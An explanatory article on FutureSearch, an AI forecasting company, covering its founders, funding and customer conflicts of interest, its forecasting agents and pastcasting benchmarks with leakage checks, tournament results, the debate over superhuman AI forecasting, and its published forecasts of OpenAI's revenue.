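# FutureSearch: AI-assisted forecasting and its published AI forecasts

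## The company and how it makes a forecast

FutureSearch builds AI systems for forecasting. A customer asks a question about the future, and minutes later the software returns a probability, a date or a number, with reasons and sources. The company also publishes tests of how well AI systems forecast, and its own forecasts about AI companies and the pace of AI progress.

Dan Schwarz and Lawrence Phillips founded FutureSearch in August 2023. Both came from Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public and scores them. Schwarz had been its chief technology officer for ten months and Phillips had led its AI team, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page *Daniel Schwarz*. Earlier, at Google, Schwarz built an internal prediction market, where employees bet on future events, and it grew to over 15,000 users. Six of the ten people on FutureSearch's team page used to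 work at Metaculus, so most of the team has experience running human forecasting, which they are now trying to automate.

### Money, products and interests

The company's legal entity, Varuna AI, Inc., sold $5,794,991 of securities in a seed round that began on November 20, 2024. Exa's *How Much Did FutureSearch Raise?* (2026) takes that figure from a data aggregator's report of a regulatory filing, and names five investors: Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures, Metaplanet Holdings, the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund and Twin Path Ventures. Two philanthropic grants have added almost a million dollars. Good Ventures lists one of $356,000 for research on generating forecasting questions automatically, and Open Philanthropy's *FutureSearch benchmark for language model forecasting* describes one of $606,600 for a test of how well language models forecast geopolitical events. Open Philanthropy,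 which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, recommended both grants on the understanding that the results would be free to the public.

FutureSearch's main product is a forecasting app. The company also sells research agents that look up facts across long lists, a kit for Python programmers, and a connector that lets Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and some other AI tools call the forecaster during a conversation. FutureSearch's *Turn Claude into an Accurate Forecaster* lists prices of $2 to $5 per forecast at high effort and $0.25 to $3 at low effort. Customers can also ask about a decision, and the software forecasts the same outcome under each option. In an example from *Forecast*, the main page of FutureSearch's documentation, raising an offer on a house in Melbourne from $566,000 to $571,000 increases the forecast chance that the seller accepts from 48% to 59%. A separate product, Stockfisher,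 ranks shares for investors.

Some of FutureSearch's customers are also subjects of its published forecasts. A March 2026 copy of its home page, stored by Longterm Wiki, lists Amazon, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic as customers of its research. In summer 2026, Schwarz declined to say how the leading AI developers regard forecasting because he has non-disclosure agreements with "a few" of them, according to The Transcript Desk's interview transcript *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Macroscopic Ventures, one of the company's seed investors, had earlier invested in Anthropic, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. A reader of a FutureSearch forecast about OpenAI cannot know what its authors have seen but may not disclose, or how much they value the customer's goodwill, though none of this proves that any forecast is slanted. The company also has a commercial interest in claiming that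 AI now forecasts at a superhuman level, because that is a claim about its own product. Schwarz has also taken a public position on policy, which is that AI development should slow down.

### Questions and scores

FutureSearch believes that most bad forecasts come from badly written questions. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Waymo runs driverless taxis, and "expand" could mean issuing a press release, getting a testing permit or carrying a paying passenger, which could happen months apart. A forecastable question specifies the event that counts, the document that would prove it and a deadline. If the question comes from a prediction market, the customer should copy the market's rules word for word, because the dull clauses often decide close cases.

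In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, a paper from FutureSearch, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) want questions that are clear and on which better research and judgment consistently lead to better results. A question about the roll of a fair die is clear, but the answer can't be used to judge a forecaster.

The Brier score is the usual measure of those results. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over many questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

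The error is squared so that forecasters score best, on average, by stating an event's true chance. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The second term is luck, which nobody can remove. The first is zero only when q equals p, so exaggeration makes the expected score worse. For an event with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average and a forecast of 90% scores 0.25.

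A forecaster is calibrated if the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. It is easy to be calibrated without being useful. Of the 1,499 questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, about 29% resolved "yes", so a forecaster who said 29% every time would have had near-perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.21. The best model they tested, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134 because it could also tell likelier events from less likely ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 but had a worse Brier score.

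When the answer is a date or a quantity, the software gives a median, which the true value is equally likely to fall above or below, and an 80% interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile. FutureSearch's median for OpenAI's first day of public trading is October 20, 2027, with an 80% interval from April 2027 to February 2029. That leaves a 10% chance that OpenAI lists before the interval and a 10% chance that it lists after it or never. Accurate 80% intervals should miss the true value one time in five. FutureSearch's *How to Forecast IPO Dates and Valuations* includes one miss. In spring 2026 the software put Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading between $320 billion and $873 billion, and by FutureSearch's own count the value was $1.28 trillion.

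### From a question to a number

The first step is to fix the resolution criteria, the exact test that will decide the answer. For the date of Anthropic's stock market listing, the criterion was the first day of trading on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq, and the answer would be "never" if no listing came within three years. If the question concerns the customer's own affairs, the customer also has to supply facts that no search can find. FutureSearch reports a case in which someone asked how many subscribers would remain at different prices. Without any background on the business, the 80% interval for keeping the price unchanged ran from 660 to 22,000. Adding two sentences about the business narrowed the interval to between 1,900 and 2,480.

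The next step is research on the present. A forecasting agent is a language model with search tools and instructions. It searches, reads the results and searches again for what is still missing, and it can delegate parts of the job to other agents. Schwarz estimates that more than 80% of the work of forecasting is research and reasoning about things anyone could check today. When the company built its first forecasters in 2023, the most common cause of bad forecasts was a mistake about the current state of affairs, for instance in the Ukraine war. An expert reading the output could see immediately that the forecast would not be good. FutureSearch therefore built Deep Research Bench, which tests only web research.

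Those early systems were hardly agents. Schwarz describes them as loops and prompt chains. A programmer wrote a fixed series of prompts, and the program fed the answer to each one into the next. An agent can go back, but a chain continued even if a later answer showed that the first search had missed the point. Schwarz dates a further change to early 2026, when newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI first made it possible to reliably get a better answer to a broad research task by using more computation. Earlier models had produced a longer answer instead.

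Next, an agent can split the question into parts. Bosse and colleagues tested this on 500 questions. For each, an agent wrote three to five smaller questions that bore on the main one, GPT-5 researched and forecast those, and Gemini 3 Pro used all of this to make the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. Bosse and colleagues call the gain significant, which slightly overstates the evidence. The split version won in 94.4% of random resamplings of the questions, just short of the customary 95%, and GPT-5 researched the smaller questions two days later, when slightly more information was available.

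Running several agents and combining their answers addresses a different problem, which is that a language model may give a different number each time. Suppose two runs say 60% and 80% and the event happens. They score 0.16 and 0.04 (lower is better), or 0.10 on average, while their midpoint of 70% scores 0.09. If the event does not happen, the midpoint scores 0.49 and the two runs average 0.50. The review *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86% of the winning bots in a fall 2025 forecasting contest combined several forecasts. But agents that use the same model and read the same pages tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging even a hundred of them removes only about half the variance.

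FutureSearch keeps secret how it combines answers, along with nearly everything else it does between finishing the research and producing the final number. Schwarz mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and teams of agents, says everyone has these techniques, and keeps the rest "under wraps". He will discuss the research, which he thinks is becoming a commodity, but not the part he thinks sets the company apart. The founders themselves complained in April 2024, in *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, that expert forecasters published probabilities on momentous questions without complete arguments or models behind them. The company's forecasts do come with reasons and citations that outsiders can check, but outsiders can't check how the company turns these into a probability of 7% rather than 15%.

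### Halving the common cold

In July 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander tried the app and described the result in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections, and he asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After two minutes the software had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and was checking whether a technical standard for air cleaning could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. The forecast cited 212 sources and cost him $8 in credits.

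The explanation listed several obstacles that would all have to be overcome. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. Under the project's own plan, products would reach the market in five to seven years at the earliest, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use. People may not bother with a daily nasal spray to avoid a mild illness. The United States does not routinely count colds, so it might be impossible to show that they had halved. The probability falls quickly when several things must all go right (four independent obstacles at even odds leave about 6%). But the last obstacle concerns measurement, so some of the 93% assigned to failure is presumably the chance that colds do halve but nobody can prove it.

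Alexander then put the question to a rival system, Preseen, which returned 8.8%. A superforecaster, someone with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, said 5% to 10%, depending on how the question's ambiguous wording was interpreted.

The closeness of the three forecasts is weak evidence that they are right. Both AI systems draw on the same public web, and the human probably reasoned from much the same facts about vaccines and viruses, so if those facts are misleading, they will affect all three forecasts. The outcome in 2040 won't show much about accuracy either. If colds have not halved by then, a forecast of 7% will score 0.005 and one of 8.8% will score 0.008, and a forecaster who said 1% without reading anything will beat both. Only a large number of resolved questions can show who is accurate, and the questions that have resolved so far mostly ran for weeks or months, not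 fourteen years. Alexander has his own doubts about long-range questions. He also asked about a US-China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers, and did not believe the forecasts even though FutureSearch and Preseen again gave similar answers, 1% and 2.2%.

(The 1% is odd for another reason. FutureSearch's current documentation limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 3% and 97%. Either the limit is newer than July or the app did not apply it.)

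### Linked forecasts

An agent that answers one question at a time can give forecasts that make little sense together. FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* gives the example of an agent that forecasts an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that Russia invades Austria. These numbers are mathematically possible, but they imply that if Russia invades any such country, it will almost certainly be Austria. The sensible fix is to raise the first number a little and cut the second a lot.

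In 2026 the company began to make such repairs automatically. Once the research agents finish, a further step compares the new answer with earlier forecasts that depend on the same underlying causes, and adjusts it if they conflict. FutureSearch calls this a world model. Its *The shared world model behind every forecast* traces the idea to 1966, when Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer at the RAND Corporation filled in grids by hand to show how each future event would change the odds of the others, but could not keep the grids up to date.

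The measured benefit is small. The company tested the step on nine forecasting agents, using past questions with known answers. The Brier score improved for all nine, by between 0.0003 and 0.0031, and four of the gains were statistically significant. On the forecasts that the step changed, the average gain was 0.0048. The company measured these gains itself, on its own benchmark.

Linked forecasts can all be wrong together. By default, each new forecast draws on the customer's earlier ones and on a shared pool of published ones. The pool includes FutureSearch's own forecasts about AI companies, so a customer who asks about OpenAI gets an answer already adjusted toward FutureSearch's own view. Asking again doesn't provide an independent check, because the earlier answer influences the later one. FutureSearch's *World Modeling* advises customers to switch this linking off when they want independent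 answers.

FutureSearch argues that a set of forecasts is rarely both consistent and wrong, since each forecast would have to be defensible alone and all of them would have to err in the same direction. Schwarz had produced such a set himself shortly before the feature's release, linking the forecasts by hand. In June 2026 a US export control forced Anthropic to withdraw its Claude Fable model, and people were betting real money on when it would return. Schwarz spent twelve to sixteen hours running a batch of FutureSearch forecasts, reviewing each one, and building several scenarios from thirty-three smaller forecasts. He began with why the government had acted, whether from a misunderstanding, for political leverage, or out of a real fear of hacking or foreign misuse. Nearly every forecast in every scenario assumed that Americans would regain access before foreigners, but the model returned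 for everyone at the same time.

An automatic consistency check would probably have found nothing to fix, because the forecasts agreed with one another. Schwarz has not worked out where the assumption came from. He acknowledges that he may have been unlucky and that one outcome is not enough to judge a forecast, but he thinks it more likely that he made the same mistake in every scenario.

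## How FutureSearch tests forecasting agents

FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) describes testing a forecasting agent in live tournaments as the slowest feedback loop in AI. An engineer who changes the agent's instructions must wait months for the questions to resolve. By then the news, the mix of questions and the rival bots will have changed too, and she can't rerun the same period with the old instructions to measure the effect of her change.

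FutureSearch instead uses pastcasting, in which an agent forecasts questions that have already resolved, using only information from before the answers were known. This produces a score within hours. Hiding the answers from the agent is difficult because they are now widely available online.

### Searching an old copy of the web

The easy method, asking a search engine for pages from before a certain date, works badly. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. For example, the related stories listed beside a 2016 article about North Korean missiles included one about a launch in December 2023. On 93 questions whose answers had leaked, a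 language model had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.108 with the leakiest pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.244 with no pages, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from leaked information.

FutureSearch instead saves copies of web pages in advance and lets agents search them with a tool called RetroSearch. According to FutureSearch's evaluations page (FutureSearch, 2026), RetroSearch first runs the agent's query live, through a service that returns Google results. It then looks for each result among its saved pages and in other archives, and discards any it can't find. A simple language model writes new preview text from the saved copy, and the agent receives a list that looks like ordinary Google results. The server also blocks every document dated after the question's cutoff, whatever the agent asks for.

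Hindsight can still affect the agent's research in one way, because today's Google chooses and orders the search results. For example, if a little-known union went on strike, Google may now rank an old article about its strike plans higher than it would have before the strike. The agent sees no pages published after the forecast date, but the ranking can steer it toward earlier pages that later turned out to matter. According to El Lahib and colleagues, FutureSearch's staff acknowledge this possible bias.

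It is unclear how much this bias matters. It affects every agent, so it should distort comparisons between agents less than it distorts their absolute scores. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) report that agents using RetroSearch were more accurate than agents using the live web, and they count this in the method's favor. But hindsight in the search ranking would produce the same result.

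FutureSearch first used RetroSearch to test web research alone. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 89 research tasks whose answers skilled people had worked out, and found that the agents did about as well on saved pages as on the live web. The benchmark now has 169 tasks. As of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led with a score of 0.553 out of 1, while the newer Opus 4.8 scored 0.502.

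### Bench to the Future

*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the company's forecasting benchmark of the same name. The first edition had 299 questions, each with tens of thousands of saved pages. The paper reported that pastcasting gave results comparable to live forecasts on questions that were still open.

Such a benchmark goes out of date quickly. Every language model has a training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, and if that date is later than the questions, the training data may include the outcomes. Most leading models soon had cutoffs later than the first edition's questions. The second edition, whose questions date from October 2025, already has the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026, seemed to draw on information that nobody could have had in October.

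The second edition has 1,417 questions, which resolved by the end of December 2025. Liptay and colleagues gave four agents the same short instructions and up to ten rounds of searching and reading per question. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score at 0.131, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.143, GPT-5.4 at 0.151 and Grok 4.20 at 0.165.

They then tested whether Opus won through better research or better judgment. All four models received the same research summaries and could not search for more. Opus scored 0.153 and fell behind Gemini, which scored 0.141. Its lead had come from finding better information, which fits Schwarz's view that most of forecasting is research.

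FutureSearch's own forecaster did better than any of them. On 1,367 of the questions, it scored 0.119, against 0.130 for Opus. A plain average of four runs (two by Opus and one each by Gemini and GPT-5.4) scored 0.125, so simple averaging can account for nearly half of the gain. For the rest, Liptay and colleagues list several methods, such as showing the agents forecasts on related questions and correcting probabilities that had been too high or too low in the past. An advantage of 0.011 is larger than it looks, since being 10 percentage points away from the true chance on every question worsens a score by only 0.010. But Liptay and colleagues warn that they may have overfitted their system by adjusting it to suit these particular questions. The paper declares no competing interests, though all five authors work at FutureSearch, which sells a forecaster. FutureSearch has published the questions,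 its own forecasts and the outcomes, so outsiders can at least check the scores.

### Where a good agent goes wrong

The same paper examines the kinds of mistakes a strong agent makes. Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus 4.6's forecasts, chosen because they were among its worst overall or its worst compared with FutureSearch's system. The experts found significant strategic reasoning errors in only 24 and judged most of the others to be good forecasts.

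In one error, Opus gave a 72% chance that a union of Nigerian university staff would declare a new nationwide strike of at least a week between mid-October and the end of December 2025. A two-week warning strike was already under way, and the union's president had threatened that the next phase would be total. The president had also said at the same press conference that the union would meet later to decide, which Opus noted during its research but left out of its final reasoning. FutureSearch's system gave a 30% chance because talks had made progress on five of seven demands, the union usually allowed a grace period, and universities close for Christmas. The union suspended the warning strike on October 22 and signed an agreement in December.

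In the other published case, a Brazilian bill on recycling and reuse had repeatedly been scheduled for a vote that never took place. Opus estimated a 30% chance of approval by the end of the year. Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit, and the government wanted an achievement to present there. None of Opus's 17 searches mentioned the summit or the climate. A second run found the connection but still estimated only 35%. FutureSearch's system estimated 70%, and the chamber passed the bill 12 days before the summit opened.

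Liptay and colleagues conclude that agents often misjudge leaders' incentives and whether leaders will do what they say. The cases illustrate this well, but they don't show that FutureSearch's system is generally better at judging leaders, because the selection favored questions where that system had beaten Opus. The benchmark also has many questions about politics and policy, so errors about politicians were bound to be common.

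### The current leaderboard

The third edition had 1,907 questions in July 2026 and now has 2,386, of which 2,015 are yes-or-no and 371 ask for a number. Each is asked as of a date in late April or May 2026. For a numeric question, the score compares the whole range of values the agent considered possible with the actual value, on the same scale as the Brier score. FutureSearch tested these agents between June and August:

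| Agent | Combined score | Yes-or-no questions | Numeric questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch | 0.116 | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.120 | 0.116 | 0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.135 | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.134 |

The combined score counts each numeric question three times, on the grounds that a numeric forecast carries more information. FutureSearch's score is therefore (2,015 × 0.112 + 3 × 371 × 0.123) ÷ (2,015 + 3 × 371) = 0.116. Numeric questions make up 16% of the benchmark and 36% of the score. The weighting doesn't affect first place, since FutureSearch leads on both kinds of question, but it helps GPT-6 Astra, which does better on numeric questions.

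The table is a poor guide to which AI company has the best forecasting model. The Claude models ran at very high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol at medium and GPT-6 Astra at low, and the table includes no Google model.

FutureSearch created the benchmark on which it ranks first. It generated the questions, built the search tool, ran the agents and entered its own system. That system combines several agent runs, including runs of Claude Opus 5, the agent in second place. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the benchmark's results, leaves out FutureSearch's entry because it isn't a single model. The entry measures how much the company adds to the best model it can pay to use, and that amount seems to be shrinking. FutureSearch's lead over the best single agent listed was 0.011 on the second edition and 0.010 on the third edition in July, and is now 0.005. The July list omitted the newest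 models at full effort because they cost too much to run, so the 0.010 probably overstates the company's lead at the time.

### Small differences

FutureSearch correctly reports the leader's advantage as highly significant, although it is only 0.005 and the 95% confidence intervals for the top two scores overlap heavily, at 0.109 to 0.123 and 0.113 to 0.128.

Most of the uncertainty in each score comes from the questions, because a surprising outcome worsens every agent's score. FutureSearch therefore takes the difference between two agents' scores on each question, which cancels much of this shared effect. It then resamples the questions thousands of times to see how much the average difference varies. If two agents' scores correlate at 0.91, as they did in one of the company's experiments, comparing them question by question makes the interval around the average difference about 30% as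 wide as it would be if the agents had answered separate sets of questions.

The method also needs many questions, because halving an interval takes four times as many. One pass through the July version cost about $2,000.

FutureSearch used this precision to study the harness, the software that runs a model's searches and steps. It ran the same models with the same prompts in its own harness and in those supplied by the models' makers. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 in OpenAI's harness, at about four times the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change in Anthropic's. If FutureSearch had tested only GPT-5.5, it would have concluded that the makers' harnesses are better in general and paid several times as much to run Claude without a significant improvement.

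At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 did worse in Anthropic's harness, by 0.007. The two harnesses tied on questions 30 days ahead, and Anthropic's did worse at 60 days because its bad misses were larger. These last results are barely significant, and with several comparisons, one or two of them could easily be luck.

### Checking for leaks

Statistical methods don't help if a model's training data contains the answers. Claude Opus 5 has a training cutoff of May 2026, the same month as many of the questions, so FutureSearch ran four checks on it.

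The first check for leaked knowledge was a quiz on events in May 2026, such as the winners of the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision. Opus 5 got none of the five questions right. Its advantage over other models was also no larger on the questions closest to its cutoff, where leaked knowledge would have helped most. It made fewer near-certain forecasts than most of its rivals, and it was never both nearly certain and right when all the others disagreed. In its biggest wins, every source its argument relied on predated the question and was available to the other agents.

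These checks make it unlikely that Opus 5 had memorized many outcomes, though five questions, mostly about sports, test its knowledge of politics only weakly. FutureSearch acknowledges that a model trained on more recent news can choose better searches, even if it has memorized no outcomes. The checks can't rule out this advantage. Training cutoffs on the board range from June 2025 to May 2026, so some of the gap between models may come from more recent training data rather than skill.

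### Live tournaments

FutureSearch treats live tournaments as the real test because a team can overfit its own benchmark. Metaculus runs several. In its summer 2026 bot tournament, FutureSearch's bot finished second of 284 with 5,784 points, behind laertes, which had 5,803. The company had advertised first place of 163 in July, while the tournament was still running. In MiniBench, a series of two-week contests, FutureSearch won three of the thirteen rounds between June and November. It has not won since September and came 15th of 561 in the latest round, but the field has grown fivefold, which makes it more likely that another bot will finish ahead by luck.

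Two other contests let bots and people forecast the same questions. In the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, two humans scored higher than FutureSearch. laertes had the top score, although Metaculus forecasters had given only a 15% chance that a bot would win that Cup, according to Astral Codex Ten. In the third-quarter Market Pulse Challenge, a finance contest, one human beat FutureSearch and led the field. Neither contest's standings changed between mid-November and early December, so they are probably final.

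These are strong results, but a Cup has only about fifty questions. FutureSearch itself argues that almost any two competent systems are statistically tied on a few dozen live questions, and the same must be true of its bot and the humans ranked near it.

Metaculus has also compared teams of its best bots with teams of its Pro forecasters, who have excellent records. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly comparisons. The Pros won all four, but the last covered the second quarter of 2025, and several generations of models have come out since. FutureSearch says the Pros also beat its own bot in earlier seasons, and that it doesn't know whether any gap remains.

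### The median superforecaster

FutureSearch's boldest claim about how its agent compares with human forecasters is based on ForecastBench, a live benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. In July the company said its agent was ahead of the median superforecaster there. FutureSearch ranked 19th of 506 entries in mid-November. In early December its best entry ranked 32nd of 588, with 66.9 points against the leader's 69.3. These rankings compare it with other entries and don't show whether it is still ahead of the median superforecaster.

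Even in July the comparison was indirect. The superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and Warren Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that newer AI systems have not answered any of the same questions. Hatch's company, Good Judgment, sells superforecasters' work, so it has as much at stake as FutureSearch, but he is right on this point. ForecastBench tries to account for the different questions by adjusting scores for difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* made the case for a tie in July.

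Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that the adjustment lowered the superforecasters' published score on one half of the benchmark by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed. That half consists of questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and entrants can see a recent market price or crowd forecast before they answer. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying that price or forecast. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none, including the superforecasters, did demonstrably better. An AI can therefore match superforecasters on these questions largely by staying close to the crowd.

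### Stocks and prediction markets

In August 2025 FutureSearch published a ranking of stocks based on its forecasts of companies' fundamentals. Ten months later, in the interview that The Transcript Desk transcribed, Schwarz said that the portfolio looked "extremely good", and Alexander reported a claim that it had beaten the market by 25%. The company has also made hundreds of trades on the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Schwarz says their profitability "fluctuates wildly".

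Schwarz doesn't think either record proves much. The stock ranking tests a method that was ten months old, and one portfolio over one period is close to a single bet, since stocks tend to rise and fall together. Profit also depends on a trader's timing, stake and fees, and on whether the person on the other side has inside information. According to Schwarz, most AIs that make money on Polymarket do so by exploiting price gaps between markets or reacting to news first, not by forecasting better than other traders.

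Luck matters a great deal too. A trader who makes 100 separate bets at even odds, with a 55% chance of winning each, will still lose money about 13% of the time. A trader with no skill will come out ahead about 46% of the time, before fees. A Brier score over 2,000 questions is much better evidence of skill than a good year in the markets, provided the questions are fair.

### Superhuman or not

FutureSearch was once a leading skeptic about superhuman AI forecasting. In September 2024 its staff published *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, which criticized four papers for misleading claims that AI could rival or beat human forecasters. They disclosed that their company would lose much of its purpose if a simple program could do this. One of the papers reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for its AI and 0.0952 for a human crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* explains that the AI had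 scored 0.0999 before the researchers recalibrated its probabilities, but not the crowd's. The AI may also have seen information from after the forecast date, because Google's dates are unreliable.

Schwarz now says that superhuman forecasting has arrived. RetroSearch deals with most of the leakage that his staff complained about, and the models are far better than they were in 2024. But to establish the claim, an AI would have to beat a team of expert humans on a large set of live questions that both sides answered at the same time, and none has done so yet. Schwarz says in The Transcript Desk's transcript that the right experiments don't exist yet.

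The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans who work in teams and have simple automated tools. They think that most of the remaining error is due to chance, and that people are already near the limit of how accurate forecasts can be. Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, wrote in July that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation.

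Alexander returned to the question in August, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, and put the odds at about 70–30 that AI will go far beyond top humans. Part of the evidence against him is a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on football games and 6% on film revenues. He replies that leagues deliberately make their games hard to predict. Smart forecasters beat a constant guess of 50% by about 0.04 Brier points in sports, while the Pros on Metaculus, where most questions are geopolitical, beat it by 0.13. This shows that geopolitics is more predictable than football, but it doesn't show that an AI could do much better than the Pros.

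Alexander's estimates of the possible gain are modest. He considers a market at 50% on an event that will in fact happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would give on average. Extrapolating from earlier advances in forecasting and chess, he gets answers between 54% and 62%. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the lower figure and still deny that it is a meaningful advantage, so the two sides may disagree more about what counts as "meaningful" than about the future. Human forecasters are improving too. In one experiment with 991 people, an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, made their forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate.

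## Its forecasts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's finances

FutureSearch has published estimates and forecasts of AI companies' finances since 2024. They are far fewer than the questions on its benchmark, but they extend much further into the future, and several can now be checked against what happened. Many concern a company's run rate, which is usually its latest monthly revenue multiplied by twelve.

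### Where OpenAI's revenue came from in 2024

On June 12, 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's annualized revenue had reached $3.4 billion. In *A breakdown of OpenAI's revenue*, Schwarz and Phillips (2024) estimated how much each product contributed. For each of the three paid ChatGPT plans, FutureSearch multiplied the number of subscribers by the monthly price and by twelve. It attributed roughly the remainder to the API, which lets programmers use OpenAI's models in their own software.

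| Product | Subscribers or seats | Monthly price | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus (individuals) | 7.72 million | $20 | $1,853 million |
| ChatGPT Enterprise (large companies) | 1.19 million | $50 | $714 million |
| ChatGPT Team (small groups) | 980,000 | $25 | $294 million |
| API | | | $539 million left over |

FutureSearch's published API figure was slightly lower, at $510 million. Both figures conflict with the $1 billion that The Information, a technology news site, had already reported for the API in March. FutureSearch replied that $1 billion was possible but would imply a slightly surprising slowdown in OpenAI's growth. By its count, OpenAI's other revenue already came to about $2.2 billion at the start of April. With another $1 billion from the API, revenue would have grown by only $200 million between then and mid-June, after growing by $1.2 billion in the first three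 months of the year.

In September, The Information reported a leaked email in which OpenAI's chief operating officer claimed more than 10 million Plus subscribers and 1 million on higher-priced plans. FutureSearch checked its estimates against the leak in *OpenAI's Financials*. It judged its numbers for Plus and the API accurate and its Enterprise number probably too high. It called its Team estimate, which the review gives as 900,000, "way too high" and said the true number was probably around 100,000.

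These grades conflict because the API estimate is what was left of Altman's total after subtracting the subscription estimates. A hundred thousand Team seats bring in $30 million a year, so $264 million of the revenue attributed to Team must have come from somewhere else. If the Plus estimate was right, the API was bringing in about $800 million. The leak leaves at most 900,000 Enterprise seats, which would raise the API figure to $977 million, almost exactly the figure FutureSearch had doubted. If the API estimate was right instead, Plus had about 9.5 million subscribers in June. The Plus and API estimates can't both have been right unless Altman's total or the assumed prices were wrong. FutureSearch says "later disclosures" support its API number but doesn't identify them.

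Readers of Schwarz and Phillips' post on the forum LessWrong questioned its inputs. One distrusted the data brokers cited for the number of Plus subscribers. Schwarz answered that people had checked every data point, and that a bug had made the software cite weak sources when a better one agreed with them. The same reader was less worried about the ratio of Enterprise to Team seats and would have been surprised if it was off by a large multiple. That ratio was the worst error. FutureSearch had estimated 1.2 Enterprise seats for each Team seat, and its own corrections imply nine or more. Schwarz had told another reader that AI did all the research with a few exceptions. The ratio was one of them, and people had to help with it because the software couldn't infer it from similar products.

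### The 2025 forecast of OpenAI's run rate

FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (2025) forecast a median revenue run rate of $39 billion for OpenAI in mid-2027, with an 80% interval from $11 billion to $70 billion. FutureSearch estimated that the run rate had been $8 billion in March 2025 and was tripling every year. At that pace, it would have reached about $95 billion by mid-2027, so the median forecast implied that growth would soon slow to roughly doubling each year.

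Growth was uneven but hardly slowed over the whole period. OpenAI's revenue run rate stayed near $25 billion in early 2026, then passed $40 billion in August. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that it was nearing $70 billion, but ten days later The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) corrected this to about $50 billion. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it was still roughly $50 billion at the end of November. A run rate that tripled every year from $8 billion would have reached $50 billion at the same date.

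That is above the old median and inside the old interval, so the 2025 forecast has not failed yet, but FutureSearch now expects it to. The November 14 version of FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and IPO Valuation* (2026) has a median of $95 billion for mid-2027 and an 80% interval from $64 billion to $145 billion. FutureSearch assumed a run rate of $63 billion to $68 billion at the end of 2026, followed by growth of 20% to 25% a quarter. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* that OpenAI expected $70 billion by the end of the year.

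The November standstill undermines the first of these assumptions. If OpenAI starts 2027 at $50 billion and grows as FutureSearch expects, it will reach $72 billion to $78 billion by mid-year, just above the 2025 interval. If it grows by less than 18% a quarter, that interval will have been wide enough. The definition could also matter. Forlini notes that companies may scale up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to explain its calculation.

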